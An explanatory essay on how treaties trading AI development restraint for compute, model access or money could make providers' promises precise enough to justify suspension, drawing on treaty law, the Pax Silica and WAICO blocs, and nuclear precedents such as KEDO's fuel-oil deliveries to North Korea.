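# Measurable access and sharing obligations for leading AI powers

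## Restraint in exchange for access: the bargain and its terms

Measurable access and sharing obligations are promises by the states that lead in artificial intelligence (AI) to give other states a set amount of computing power, model access or money by a stated date. They are part of a kind of agreement that has so far only been proposed, in which most states would accept limits on building advanced AI and the few leading states would share the benefits with them in return. A *provider state* is a leading AI power that has promised access, money or cooperation on these terms. A *recipient state* has accepted the restrictions, and may want the right to stop following them if a provider state breaks its promise.

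*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one detailed version of the limits. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The limits apply to *compute*, the processing power that goes into an AI system, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took roughly four times the ceiling. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (AI chips with the same total performance as 16 Nvidia H100s, which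 cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. So a country with no AI company would still give up the chance to train a model like DeepSeek-R1 later on, and its universities would lose the freedom to run a cluster worth a few million dollars without inspectors.

A recipient state would want to make its restraint depend on the benefits mostly because the two sides perform at different times. The recipient stops on the day the agreement takes effect, while the provider delivers over years and can reconsider at each instalment whether to continue. Meanwhile, the recipient's engineers may leave and its firms may turn to other work, so that it has less to bargain with each year. Its restraint is the one thing it holds that the provider still wants, if Scher and colleagues are right that a halt must extend to every country to be effective.

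The best argument against a right to suspend rests on the same premise. If the limits prevent a catastrophe, then a state that lifts them because a shipment of chips came late endangers everybody, including itself. A recipient state could instead suspend only some of its duties and keep to the training ceiling. But the duties it can safely suspend are likely to be the ones the provider state cares about least, which weakens the threat, and no treaty wording can fully solve this problem.

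### Breach, suspension and the default rule

An *obligation* is a duty that a party owes under an agreement, and a *sharing obligation* is a provider state's duty to deliver compute, model access, money, evaluation places or research cooperation. A *breach* is a failure to perform an obligation. The two relevant remedies, suspension and termination, come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (English text in FCDO, 1980). *Suspension* temporarily releases the parties from performing the treaty toward each other, but they must meanwhile refrain from acts that tend to obstruct its resumption (Article 72). *Termination* permanently ends the duty to perform, though rights that the parties acquired beforehand survive (Article 70).

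If a treaty has no breach clause, Article 60 supplies the default. It covers only a *material* breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to invoke it as a ground for suspending or terminating the treaty, in whole or in part. In a treaty among many states, the other parties may suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state. Any other party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, but only if the treaty is of such a character that a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every party.

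Suppose thirty states have signed an AI agreement, and a provider state has promised one of them 10,000 H100-equivalents by 31 December but delivered 6,000. If the recipient claims a material breach, the provider will reply that the treaty's purpose is to prevent dangerous AI and that chip deliveries are a side arrangement. Drafters could forestall this reply by writing the benefits into the treaty's stated purpose, but the parties would still have to argue over whether a 40% shortfall violates an essential provision or is only late performance.

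Even if the recipient state wins that argument, each of the three routes fits its case badly. Unanimity requires the consent of the provider state's allies. Suspension between the two states alone is nearly meaningless for a training limit, since a country cannot exceed the ceiling toward one party and respect it toward the other twenty-eight. Any party could invoke the third route if a leading power secretly trained a model far past the ceiling, because that would radically change every party's position, but a late shipment to one country would not.

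The procedure is slow as well. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. If one objects, the parties must seek a settlement by peaceful means. After twelve months without one, any of them may request conciliation under Article 66. The Convention's annex allows about four months to appoint the five conciliators, if everyone meets the deadlines, and another twelve for their report. A recipient state that completed this process could wait about 28 months from the first objection for a report that is not binding.

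States can write better terms into the treaty themselves. Article 60 leaves intact any treaty provision that applies in the event of a breach, and Article 57 permits suspension in conformity with the treaty's own terms. One such term is a *suspension trigger*, a stated event, here a missed delivery, that entitles a recipient state to pause its own duties. In the example, the trigger might provide that if fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents are in operation by 31 December, and the provider state has not made up the shortfall within 90 days, the recipient state may suspend certain listed duties. The parties then need to establish only how many H100-equivalents were in operation on two dates. They don't have to decide what is essential to the treaty's purpose or obtain a third state's consent. The provider state also benefits, because it knows in advance how long a delay will be tolerated and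 which duties the recipient may suspend. But a state can meet a numerical target without delivering what the number is meant to measure, and a usable trigger has to meet further tests.

### What there is to share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sort the possible benefits into three groups. The first is the compute, data, technical talent and information about training methods used to develop AI. The second is access to finished systems. The third is financial proceeds, such as a share of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue. Clare, Manning and Dennis give examples of each in a summary with the same title. Governments could pool compute as European states pool resources for particle physics at CERN, companies could charge lower prices in poorer countries,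 and a global fund could hold shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

The form of access to finished systems matters a great deal. A model is, in practice, its *weights*, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, alter it, and keep using it after relations with the supplier break down. An *application programming interface* (API) gives much less. The customer's software sends requests over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and return the answers. The developer keeps the weights and can close the account at any time. A promise of "access to advanced AI" could mean either of these, or just a subscription to a chat product.

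Each group has a weakness in a restraint agreement. Compute would let a recipient state build something of its own, which Clare and colleagues call technological self-determination, but chips are what the agreement restricts. One option is to separate *training*, which makes a model, from *inference*, which runs a finished one. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to tell these two uses apart, and a provider state could then offer chips for inference only, but the recipient state would have to keep inspectors on site. Clare and colleagues consider access to systems relatively tractable, though it needs safeguards against misuse, and access through an API can end overnight. Money leaves the recipient the most freedom but does little for a country that wants to help develop the technology.

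Dennis and colleagues discuss five challenges common to all three groups, and two of them would weaken a recipient state's side of the bargain. The first is that the market may deliver the benefit anyway. They note in their summary that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that API prices are falling fast. A provider state could then claim to "deliver" what its companies would have sold regardless, and the recipient state would have given up its training rights for nothing. The second is coercion. Powerful states may use the benefits to press weaker ones into policies against their interests, and a country that has stopped building AI has fewer alternatives. This danger is a fair argument for making restraint conditional on delivery, since that gives the weaker state some leverage.

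Two more candidates don't fit neatly into the GovAI groups. *Evaluation* means testing models for dangerous abilities or unreliable behaviour, and a state that takes part learns what a model can do without possessing the model. *Research cooperation* covers joint projects and the training of scientists. Dennis and colleagues count talent among the resources, but a joint project also produces findings, and the partners have to agree on who owns them and who may publish them.

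### The two blocs in late 2026

Two groupings have formed around the two leading powers, and neither has struck this bargain. The United States launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with allies such as Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, to secure supply chains for chips, minerals and energy. The founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, comes closest to promising delivery where the signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the technologies of the AI economy. This commits them only to try. The text gives no amounts or dates, and no test of who counts as trusted. Elsewhere the signatories affirm, recognise, encourage and believe, but do not promise access.

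Pax Silica's members also promise no restraint in AI development. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex, 2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a further declaration under the initiative in June 2026, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, and that ten countries became members that week. The EU joined as well, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). If members give anything in exchange for access, it is alignment on supply chains and on protecting sensitive technology.

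The Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based on a treaty that representatives of 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Others followed, and by 12 August China's foreign minister put the number of founding states at 38, according to Sytnik's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines the agreement article by article. The agreement's purposes include bridging the "AI divide" by making AI technologies and services more accessible. Its functions include a platform to match supply with demand among members, cooperation on building capacity, and joint work on open-source systems. *After the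 World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European standards project in China, also lists personnel training and joint research.

None of these functions comes with an amount, a deadline or a named supplier. The numbers in the agreement concern members' own duties. Members must make annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union and give at least a year's notice before withdrawing. At WAICO's first summit, Iran's delegation was still asking for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, as Tehran Times reported in *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Members can hardly claim a breach over access that nobody has undertaken to supply. Sytnik notes that if they tried, the agreement provides for consultations but not compulsory arbitration.

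Pressure over access in this system runs from provider to recipient. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then became a founding member of WAICO. Sytnik writes that Washington has drafted a warning that states joining the rival Chinese system may lose their place in the American one, though she stresses that it remains a draft. It would let the provider state withdraw benefits over the recipient's conduct, while Kazakhstan has no matching right if the benefits never come.

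Probably no AI agreement now in force lets a party suspend its duties because promised benefits have not arrived. The Pax Silica declaration contains no duty firm enough to suspend. WAICO's agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the starting date, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement. The exit Magliveras describes is withdrawal, after a year's notice and with contributions still payable. The Council of Europe's convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Magliveras reported in August 2026 that no state had ratified it.

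### What treaty proposals offer

The published proposals are more specific about restraint than about benefits. Scher and colleagues specify their training thresholds to the order of magnitude. To attract other states, they suggest "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", with economic sanctions where stronger incentives prove necessary. Dennis and colleagues, who survey options rather than propose a treaty, suggest tying access to compliance with safety protocols. In both cases, the provider state continues the benefits only if the other state complies. In these passages, neither group gives a quantity or date for the benefits, or considers what a state that has complied could do if the infrastructure never arrived.

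That omission would hurt recipient states under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and other powerful states joining as necessary. These states are also the most likely providers. Without a trigger in the text, a recipient state with a complaint about undelivered compute would presumably have to take it to the governments that had failed to deliver it.

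## When a promise is precise enough to justify suspension

A recipient state that suspends its duties has to show other governments that the provider state failed to deliver, which is possible only if the wording of the promise allows it. Five tests identify the promises that can support a suspension trigger.

1. The text states a quantity, such as 10,000 H100-equivalents.
2. The text states the date by which that quantity is due.
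3. A shortfall counts as the provider state's own failure, even when a private company was supposed to make the delivery.
4. The recipient state can observe the result without relying on the provider state's account of it.
5. The *metric*, meaning the quantity by which the parties judge performance, tracks the benefit that the recipient state bargained for.

A promise that lacks a quantity or a date can never be overdue. If the text doesn't say who is responsible for a shortfall, the provider state can admit that the chips are missing and blame the manufacturer. If the recipient can't observe the result, the dispute rests on the two governments' conflicting claims. A poor metric probably does the most damage, because the provider state can meet its obligation exactly as written and deliver nothing useful, and the recipient has no grounds for complaint.

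Sharing obligations are often easier to check than the restraints they are exchanged for, because the recipient either has what was promised or doesn't. Its officials can count the chips in a building or read a bank balance, so the weaker party, unusually, has the better evidence. To check a restraint, inspectors have to establish that something is absent everywhere, so a single undeclared data centre would defeat the training ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

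This advantage shrinks when the promise depends on comparing what the recipient gets with what the provider keeps. A recipient can tell whether it has access to a model, but not whether customers in the provider state use the same one. The provider needs evidence too, since a recipient that wants to escape the training ceiling could leave chips in their crates and report a shortfall. A delivery record signed by both governments, or a meter read by an outside body, would settle many of these disputes.

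### Promises about what companies will do

Governments that promise chips or models are mostly promising things that private companies own. A provider state might promise not to block its companies, for instance by agreeing to grant export licences for up to 10,000 H100-equivalents a year. Or it might promise that 10,000 H100-equivalents will be operating in the recipient state by 31 December, whoever supplies them.

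Suppose the manufacturer then sells its whole output to a domestic buyer who pays more. The provider state has still kept the licensing promise, so the recipient state has no chips and no grounds for suspension. Under the delivery promise, the recipient would have grounds for suspension. To prevent that, the provider state would have to buy the chips itself or reserve part of the manufacturer's output under contract. Most provider states would therefore prefer the licensing promise, which gives the recipient permission to buy but no assurance of supply.

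No one has to prove bad faith to show that the delivery promise was broken. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Concept of Legalization* that a state is responsible for breaching a legal obligation whether or not its officials intended the breach. They also list defences allowed under international law, including necessity and a material change in conditions. A provider state whose main chip factory had burned down would surely raise both. Drafters can shorten disputes over such defences by listing the accepted excuses in advance. One excuse should cover the recipient's own failures, because a provider state isn't at fault if the chips arrive at a data centre with no electricity.

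### Vague promises in the nuclear and trade treaties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968, is the best-known exchange of restraint for access to a technology. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, Article IV commits all parties to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop those uses further, especially in states without nuclear weapons.

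Article IV fails all five tests. It sets no amount or date, unlike some later nuclear agreements that promised a specific tonnage of fuel. The duty to contribute falls on any state in a position to help, so no particular government owes anything to any particular recipient. A recipient can count the reactors and medical isotopes it receives, but it can't observe how much exchange would have been possible, and there is no metric to compare with the benefit. According to an article from the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, "facilitate" is also a far weaker verb than "shall".

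In *NPT Article IV*, a statement he made as a US official to the 2005 treaty review conference, Ford (2005) took the treaty's promise of the "fullest possible" exchange as an acknowledgement that cooperation may be limited. He argued that no party has to cooperate with any given state or share any specific technology, and that a recipient's right to benefits depends on its compliance with its duties not to seek weapons. On this reading, a supplier may stop cooperating if the recipient breaks those duties, but the recipient can never show that the supplier has broken its own promise.

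Goodman (2026), who spent thirty years at the US State Department, writes in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that the vagueness of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was deliberate. Several countries proposed amendments that would have created duties to supply nuclear fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States made clear that Article IV would not override export controls or intellectual property rights, or compel anyone to supply anything.

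The same negotiators did set deadlines for inspections. Under Article III, the original members without nuclear weapons had to start negotiating an inspection agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to have it in operation within 18 months of starting. The treaty has no timetable for delivering the benefits promised to these recipients. The only remedy it gives a recipient that feels cheated is withdrawal, on three months' notice, if the state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

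Goodman's figures are the best defence of the NPT's vague promise of assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology, spent $2.5 million on such assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. He calculates that the increase is about 50% more than inflation, population growth and the agency's growing membership can explain, and he credits the NPT with part of it. Assistance can evidently grow for decades under a vague promise. But these are worldwide totals, and they depend on what donors choose to give. If assistance to one country had stopped in 1990, that country could not have shown a default under Article IV.

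The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) rests on a similar exchange. It obliges members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents, copyright and other intellectual property, and poorer members expected technology in return. Article 66.2 requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, a group that the United Nations defines. Because governments have a duty only to encourage these transfers, a tax break that no company used might satisfy the article, although some lawyers read it as requiring incentives that work.

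*Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (Moon, 2008) reviewed every report on this duty that developed countries submitted to the WTO's TRIPS Council between 1999 and 2007. The reports listed 292 programmes. Only 90 specifically targeted least developed countries that belonged to the WTO, and only 64 of those involved any technology transfer. That is 22% of the total, even on a generous count that included support for primary education. Australia reported about $300 million in governance aid without specifying which part of it, if any, was technological. Ireland said it did no technology transfer, but argued that its aid for basic needs would help countries benefit from transfers by others.

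Moon's findings suggest why nobody could hold these governments to their promise. The agreement defines neither "technology transfer" nor "developed country". Of the 22 governments and bodies that reported, including the European Union, only five defined technology transfer. The reporting rate also depends on which countries count as developed. Of the 30 members of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, 21 had reported at least once, but only about a third of the 60 countries that the World Bank classed as high-income had done so. The evidence came from the governments being assessed, and none of them reported every year.

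Even complete reports would not have shown whether the programmes were additional to what the governments would have done anyway. Only Sweden expressly linked one of its programmes to Article 66.2. No least developed country had brought a complaint to the WTO by 2008, and Moon thought one unlikely, partly because nobody could tell how the judges would rule.

Better reporting rules did not solve the problem. From 2003 the TRIPS Council required full reports every three years with annual updates. *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (Moon, 2011) repeated the analysis and again found little evidence of incentives beyond business as usual. The LDC Group (2018), which represents the least developed countries at the WTO, complained that the reports still did not make clear what the incentives were or whether they led to any transfer. *Towards a Development Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article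 71.1* (2026), published by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, calls for a review of the whole agreement based on empirical indicators. TRIPS has required such a review from the start, but its members have never carried one out.

Moon observed that this record bears on the credibility of similar offers in other treaties, and the wording of current AI partnerships gives little reason to expect better. The United Nations Development Programme and the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, have agreed to improve access to computing infrastructure for priority AI pilot projects in Africa. iAfrica, a South African news site, considers this more testable than the usual partnership announcement because it names infrastructure as something to deliver. But the partners have not published a funding figure, number of pilots, compute allocation, timeline or compute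 supplier. African developers gave up nothing for this promise, so its vagueness does them little harm, but a state that had stopped training large models in exchange for it would be much worse off.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, call the notions of "sharing" and "benefits" nebulous and contested, and warn that sharing may amount to dependency. A treaty that promised "AI benefits" without defining them would invite the same padding that Moon found in the reports on Article 66.2.

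### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish *rules*, which define compliance in advance, from *standards*, which leave it to be judged afterwards. A 50-mile-per-hour speed limit is a rule, and a ban on reckless driving is a standard. A promise of 10,000 H100-equivalents by 31 December is a rule, while a promise of the "fullest possible exchange" is a standard at best.

Abbott and colleagues explain why standards work badly between states. They classify international commitments by how binding they are, how precise they are, and how far the parties delegate their interpretation to a third party such as a court. Domestic law can use phrases like "due care" because courts build up precedents that give them meaning. Most international agreements have no such court, so governments usually interpret the vague norms that bind them, and no legislature can overrule a self-serving reading. Ford's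 interpretation of Article IV is an example.

A vague clause is hard to enforce even in a well-drafted treaty. Abbott and colleagues rate TRIPS high on obligation, precision and delegation, and the WTO can rule on disputes about it. That helps patent owners, whose rights the agreement spells out, far more than the countries waiting for technology under Article 66.2. A recipient state should therefore check that the clause containing its benefit is precise, however precise the rest of the treaty is.

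*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) argues that rules usually take more work to write, because the drafters have to settle their content beforehand. Standards take more work to apply, because everyone who wants to comply has to guess what they require and an adjudicator has to decide afterwards. People can also find out more easily what a rule requires, so they are more likely to comply with it. Quarterly deliveries to thirty states over ten years would create 1,200 occasions to ask whether a provider state had performed. Negotiators would do better to define performance once, in the agreement, than to leave it open to dispute at every delivery, especially if there is no adjudicator.

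However, a precise rule does not always constrain more than a vague one, as Abbott and colleagues point out. If drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 40, that instruction will slow them more than a limit of 55. Similarly, a provider state that would willingly have supplied 15,000 chips may treat a promise of 10,000 as permission to stop there. Precise drafting can also create exceptions that a general phrase would not contain.

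Kaplow also points out that rules can cover too much or too little. This is a serious problem for AI, where an amount of compute that looks generous in 2026 may be trivial by 2030. A promise of "adequate" compute would adjust, but the provider state would decide what was adequate. Indexing the amount or setting a date to renegotiate it would solve part of the problem without leaving the figure to the provider. Drafters can also pair a rule with a general standard, as the Treaty of Rome did when it banned price-fixing by name along with other distortions of competition.

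The remaining objection is that provider states may refuse to sign anything precise. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states often prefer less exact or less binding commitments, and the history of Article IV supports this claim. A recipient state may have to choose between a vague promise and none. It can reasonably accept the vague one if its own concessions are small or easy to reverse. It has much less reason to dismantle its AI industry for a promise that only the other side will interpret.

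### Goodhart's law

Once the parties have agreed on a number, it may stop being a good measure because it has become a target. This problem is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities rely on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy. Central banks had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved with spending, but when they tried to steer the economy by controlling those measures, banks and their customers changed their behaviour and the relationship weakened.

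Goodhart's law can also apply to a sharing obligation. Before a treaty, the number of chips that a country imports is a fair guide to the computing power it can use, because buyers don't pay for chips that they can't run. Once a treaty requires a certain number of chips, the provider state has no duty to supply anything else, so it can save money on things such as cables, software and repairs. A *loophole* is a way to satisfy the metric without delivering the benefit it stands for, and Goodhart's law implies that loopholes will grow as more depends on the metric.

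The reports on Article 66.2 contain a mild version of this. Many governments listed training in intellectual property law as technology transfer, and Moon counted it as such. Critics had complained that this training hindered technology transfer by pushing poor countries to adopt stricter protection than TRIPS requires. If they were right, some of the programmes that counted toward performance reduced technology transfer.

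A metric that tracks the benefit more closely often makes it harder to attribute a poor result to the provider. For example, drafters could measure the research that scientists in the recipient state complete with the new chips, but that research also depends on how the state runs its universities, so the provider could fairly deny responsibility for a shortfall. Drafters will usually have to settle for something in between, such as the computing hours that users could actually book.

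The risk that a provider state will game a numerical target, as Goodhart's law predicts, is not a good reason to leave the number out. A state that exploits a loophole in a chip count still has to ship the chips, whereas under wording like that of Article IV it could ship nothing and remain in compliance.

### False triggers and missed defaults

Errors can occur even when the provider is honest and the metric is sound. A *false trigger* occurs when suspension becomes available although the provider state delivered the benefit. A *missed default* occurs when the metric is satisfied although the provider state did not deliver the benefit. Both loopholes and inaccurate measurement cause missed defaults.

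Suppose a provider state has promised 100 units of compute, and the measurement has random errors with a standard deviation of 10 units. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of readings will fall within 10 units of the true amount. Because readings vary, the parties allow a *tolerance band*, a shortfall too small to meet the trigger. They set it at 15 units, so the trigger is a reading below 85.

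When the provider delivers all 100 units, the reading falls below 85 only if the measurement error exceeds one and a half standard deviations, which happens 6.7% of the time. When it delivers only 70, the reading is 85 or more equally often, and the default goes unnoticed. Moving the threshold makes one of these mistakes less frequent and the other more frequent.

| Trigger: a reading below | False trigger when 100 units arrive | Missed default when 70 units arrive |
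|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 85 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 90 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

These rates apply to a single delivery, and the chance of a false trigger grows with each one. If the provider state delivers in full every year for ten years, and each year's error is independent, the line at 85 gives about an even chance of at least one false trigger. The line at 90 gives an 82% chance.

A *cure period*, the time a provider state has to make up a shortfall before suspension is allowed, helps if the parties measure again when it ends. A full delivery would produce two independent readings below 85 only about 0.4% of the time. But a provider that delivered 70 units and made no effort to supply the rest would avoid suspension if either reading were 85 or higher, which raises the rate of missed defaults from 6.7% to 12.9%.

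More accurate measurement reduces both kinds of error at once. The average of four independent readings has a standard deviation of 5, so with the line at 85 each kind of error falls to about 0.1%. Averaging reduces only random errors, so four readings from the same faulty meter are no better than one.

Greater accuracy also lets the provider state deliver slightly less than it promised with less risk of being caught. With a standard deviation of 10, a government that quietly delivers 90 units runs a 31% risk of a reading below 85. With a standard deviation of 1, it could deliver 87 every year at a risk of about 2%, and 87 would in effect become the promise. The parties should therefore narrow the tolerance band as their instruments improve. If they averaged four readings, they could raise the line from 85 to 92.5 and keep the false trigger rate at 6.7%, while catching a delivery of 85 as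 reliably as they previously caught one of 70.

Statistical analysis can't show which error is worse. A missed default mainly harms the recipient state, which stays bound while it receives 70% of what it was owed. A false trigger hurts a provider state that kept its promise, and may endanger states outside the dispute if the recipient responds by lifting its limits on AI training. That is a reason to set the line low, at 80 or less, wherever suspension would affect the training limits. Where the recipient could suspend only its financial contributions, a line at 90 would be easier to defend.

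## Fuel, reactors and sanctions relief: measured promises in nuclear agreements

Three nuclear agreements made one state's restraint depend on deliveries from others, and each defined the deliveries differently. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea a fixed tonnage of fuel oil every year and two nuclear reactors by a target date. In 2007 five governments promised North Korea more oil in exchange for steps toward disarmament. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for the removal of sanctions, which the other parties set out as a list of legal acts. All three broke down, though late or missing deliveries were only part of the reason.

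### The oil that North Korea could count

The 1994 Agreed Framework required North Korea to freeze its nuclear programme at once and dismantle it later. The freeze covered a small working reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction, and a partly built plant for separating plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from spent fuel. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors were monitoring the freeze by late November 1994, about a month after the agreement was signed, according to *IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). North Korea therefore performed most of its early duties before it received any oil.

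In return, the United States agreed to arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, which power stations burn. The two governments set the amount at 150,000 tonnes for the year ending in October 1995 and 500,000 tonnes a year after that, until the first reactor was finished. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), which the United States, Japan and South Korea founded in March 1995, bought most of the oil.

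The delivery record comes from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) and from the annual report that KEDO (2002) published for 2001.

| Oil year ending in October | Tonnes supplied | Last delivery | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 150,393 | October 1995 | none |
| 1996 | 500,000 | October 1996 | none |
| 1997 | 500,327 | January 1998 | 3 months |
| 1998 | 499,910 | February 1999 | 4 months |
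| 2000 | 500,000 | February 2001 | 4 months |
| 2001 | 500,000 | February 2002 | 4 months |

GAO's figures end in July 1999, when KEDO had delivered 246,777 tonnes of that year's allotment. KEDO's running total shows that the rest arrived later. By the end of 2001, KEDO had delivered about 3.10 million tonnes, more than 98% of the 3.15 million due by that October.

The figures make the defaults easy to see, but they don't show everything that went wrong. KEDO met the 1996 deadline by shipping 103,500 tonnes in October, over a fifth of the year's oil, to ports that could not unload large quantities quickly. In some other months it shipped nothing. The annual total gave KEDO no reason to spread out the shipments, although a power station needs fuel all year. GAO found that delays in unloading cost KEDO about $3 million.

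Even the date of a delivery could be disputed. The Arms Control Association reported that the last of the 1997 oil arrived in early December but that emptying the ships might take several weeks, which probably explains why GAO's table runs to January. A treaty with a 60-day cure period would have needed to specify whether oil counts as delivered when the ship docks or when it has been unloaded.

KEDO delivered oil late mainly because it ran out of money. The United States had promised North Korea a set tonnage, but Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress in 1995 that he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year, with other countries paying the rest. The oil for 1996 cost $67 million. Because the promise was in tonnes, KEDO bore the risk of price changes instead of North Korea. Between 1996 and 1999 the price, including freight, ranged from under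 $86 to over $136 a tonne, and KEDO borrowed to cover the expense.

North Korea pressed for specific dates for all upcoming deliveries, including those in future years. In February 1999 KEDO gave it a schedule for the first time, but the schedule was provisional because it depended on funding that national legislatures had not yet approved. If the Agreed Framework had excused delays caused by lack of funds, North Korea would have had no default to complain about in most of these years.

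### What the shortfalls led to

In 1997 North Korea responded to the missed deadline with only a stiff reminder, perhaps because it had caused some of the delay itself. The situation was more serious in 1998. *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), the record of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that July, opens with Senator Craig Thomas reporting that KEDO was $47 million in debt and had delivered 152,000 of the year's 500,000 tonnes of fuel. A State Department official put the debt at $38 million. Thomas said that North Korea had begun maintenance work at its plutonium plant because KEDO had fallen behind, and he quoted North Korea's warning that the consequences might be "unpredictably serious".

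US contributions to KEDO then rose from $25 million in 1997 to $50 million in 1998 and $65 million in 1999. The shortfall was probably not the only cause, since North Korea also alarmed Congress by firing a long-range missile over Japan in August 1998. But Thomas and his colleagues could argue about a precise gap of 348,000 tonnes, and nobody at the hearing disputed that the oil was owed. In December 1998 a US State Department spokesman conceded that the government had met most, but not all, of its oil obligations for the year.

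A suspension clause might have made this worse. Suppose the Agreed Framework had included one with a 15% tolerance band and a 90-day cure period. By the end of October 2001, KEDO had delivered about 400,000 tonnes toward that year's total, a 20% shortfall. By the end of December the shortfall was 45,665 tonnes, or 9%, which was within the band, so North Korea could not have suspended the freeze. Without the tolerance band, it could have done so in mid-January, a few weeks before the last cargo arrived.

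The late oil cargoes would have been a poor reason for North Korea to restart its plutonium programme. At the end of 2001 it had about 296,000 tonnes of KEDO's oil in storage, enough for almost eight months at its current rate of use, and its tanks were nearly full. The late deliveries were still a default, but they had little effect on the country's electricity supply.

The annual figure was also a poor guide to that supply. According to GAO, negotiators based the 500,000 tonnes on what a single plant, at Sonbong, would burn at full capacity, but it ran at about 40%. The two governments then let other plants burn the oil, until seven were using it. KEDO could measure its deliveries to the ports far more easily than it could track how the oil was used. It fitted meters in the plants to check that North Korea used the oil only for heat and electricity, but power cuts and coal dust disrupted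 the meters, and KEDO sometimes had to accept North Korea's own figures. US officials acknowledged some evidence that perhaps 5% of the oil had gone to other uses.

### The reactors

The United States promised the reactors in much weaker terms. Under the text in "The World and Japan" Database (1994), it would "undertake to make arrangements for the provision" of reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, "by a target date of 2003". The capacity is specified, but the date is only an aim, and the United States' duty is to organise other people's work.

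The parties were supposed to agree on a binding schedule later. A summary by the US government's information agency, USIA (1995), says that they planned to conclude a separate protocol on delivery dates in 1997. In September 1999 GAO reported that they still had no agreed schedule. KEDO's main construction contract, worth about $4.2 billion, took effect only in February 2000, and according to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*, workers poured the foundations of the reactor buildings in August 2002. By then the first reactor was no longer expected in 2003, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* gives 2008 as the earliest likely date for it to start operating.

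It would have been hard to decide when the United States had defaulted. No target date passed until the end of 2003, although it was clear years earlier that the reactors would be late. Each side could also blame the other for much of the delay. The intended turbine supplier declined to take part, so KEDO had to find another. North Korea withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site in April 2000 during a dispute over contract terms, and KEDO's contractor brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan.

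KEDO also could not ship key nuclear components until the IAEA was satisfied that North Korea had accounted for its nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Another KEDO delay* reported that the project was already about seven years behind, and that verification would take three to five years even with full cooperation, which North Korea was refusing. A trigger based on the completion date would therefore have needed a rule for dividing responsibility for the delay between the two sides.

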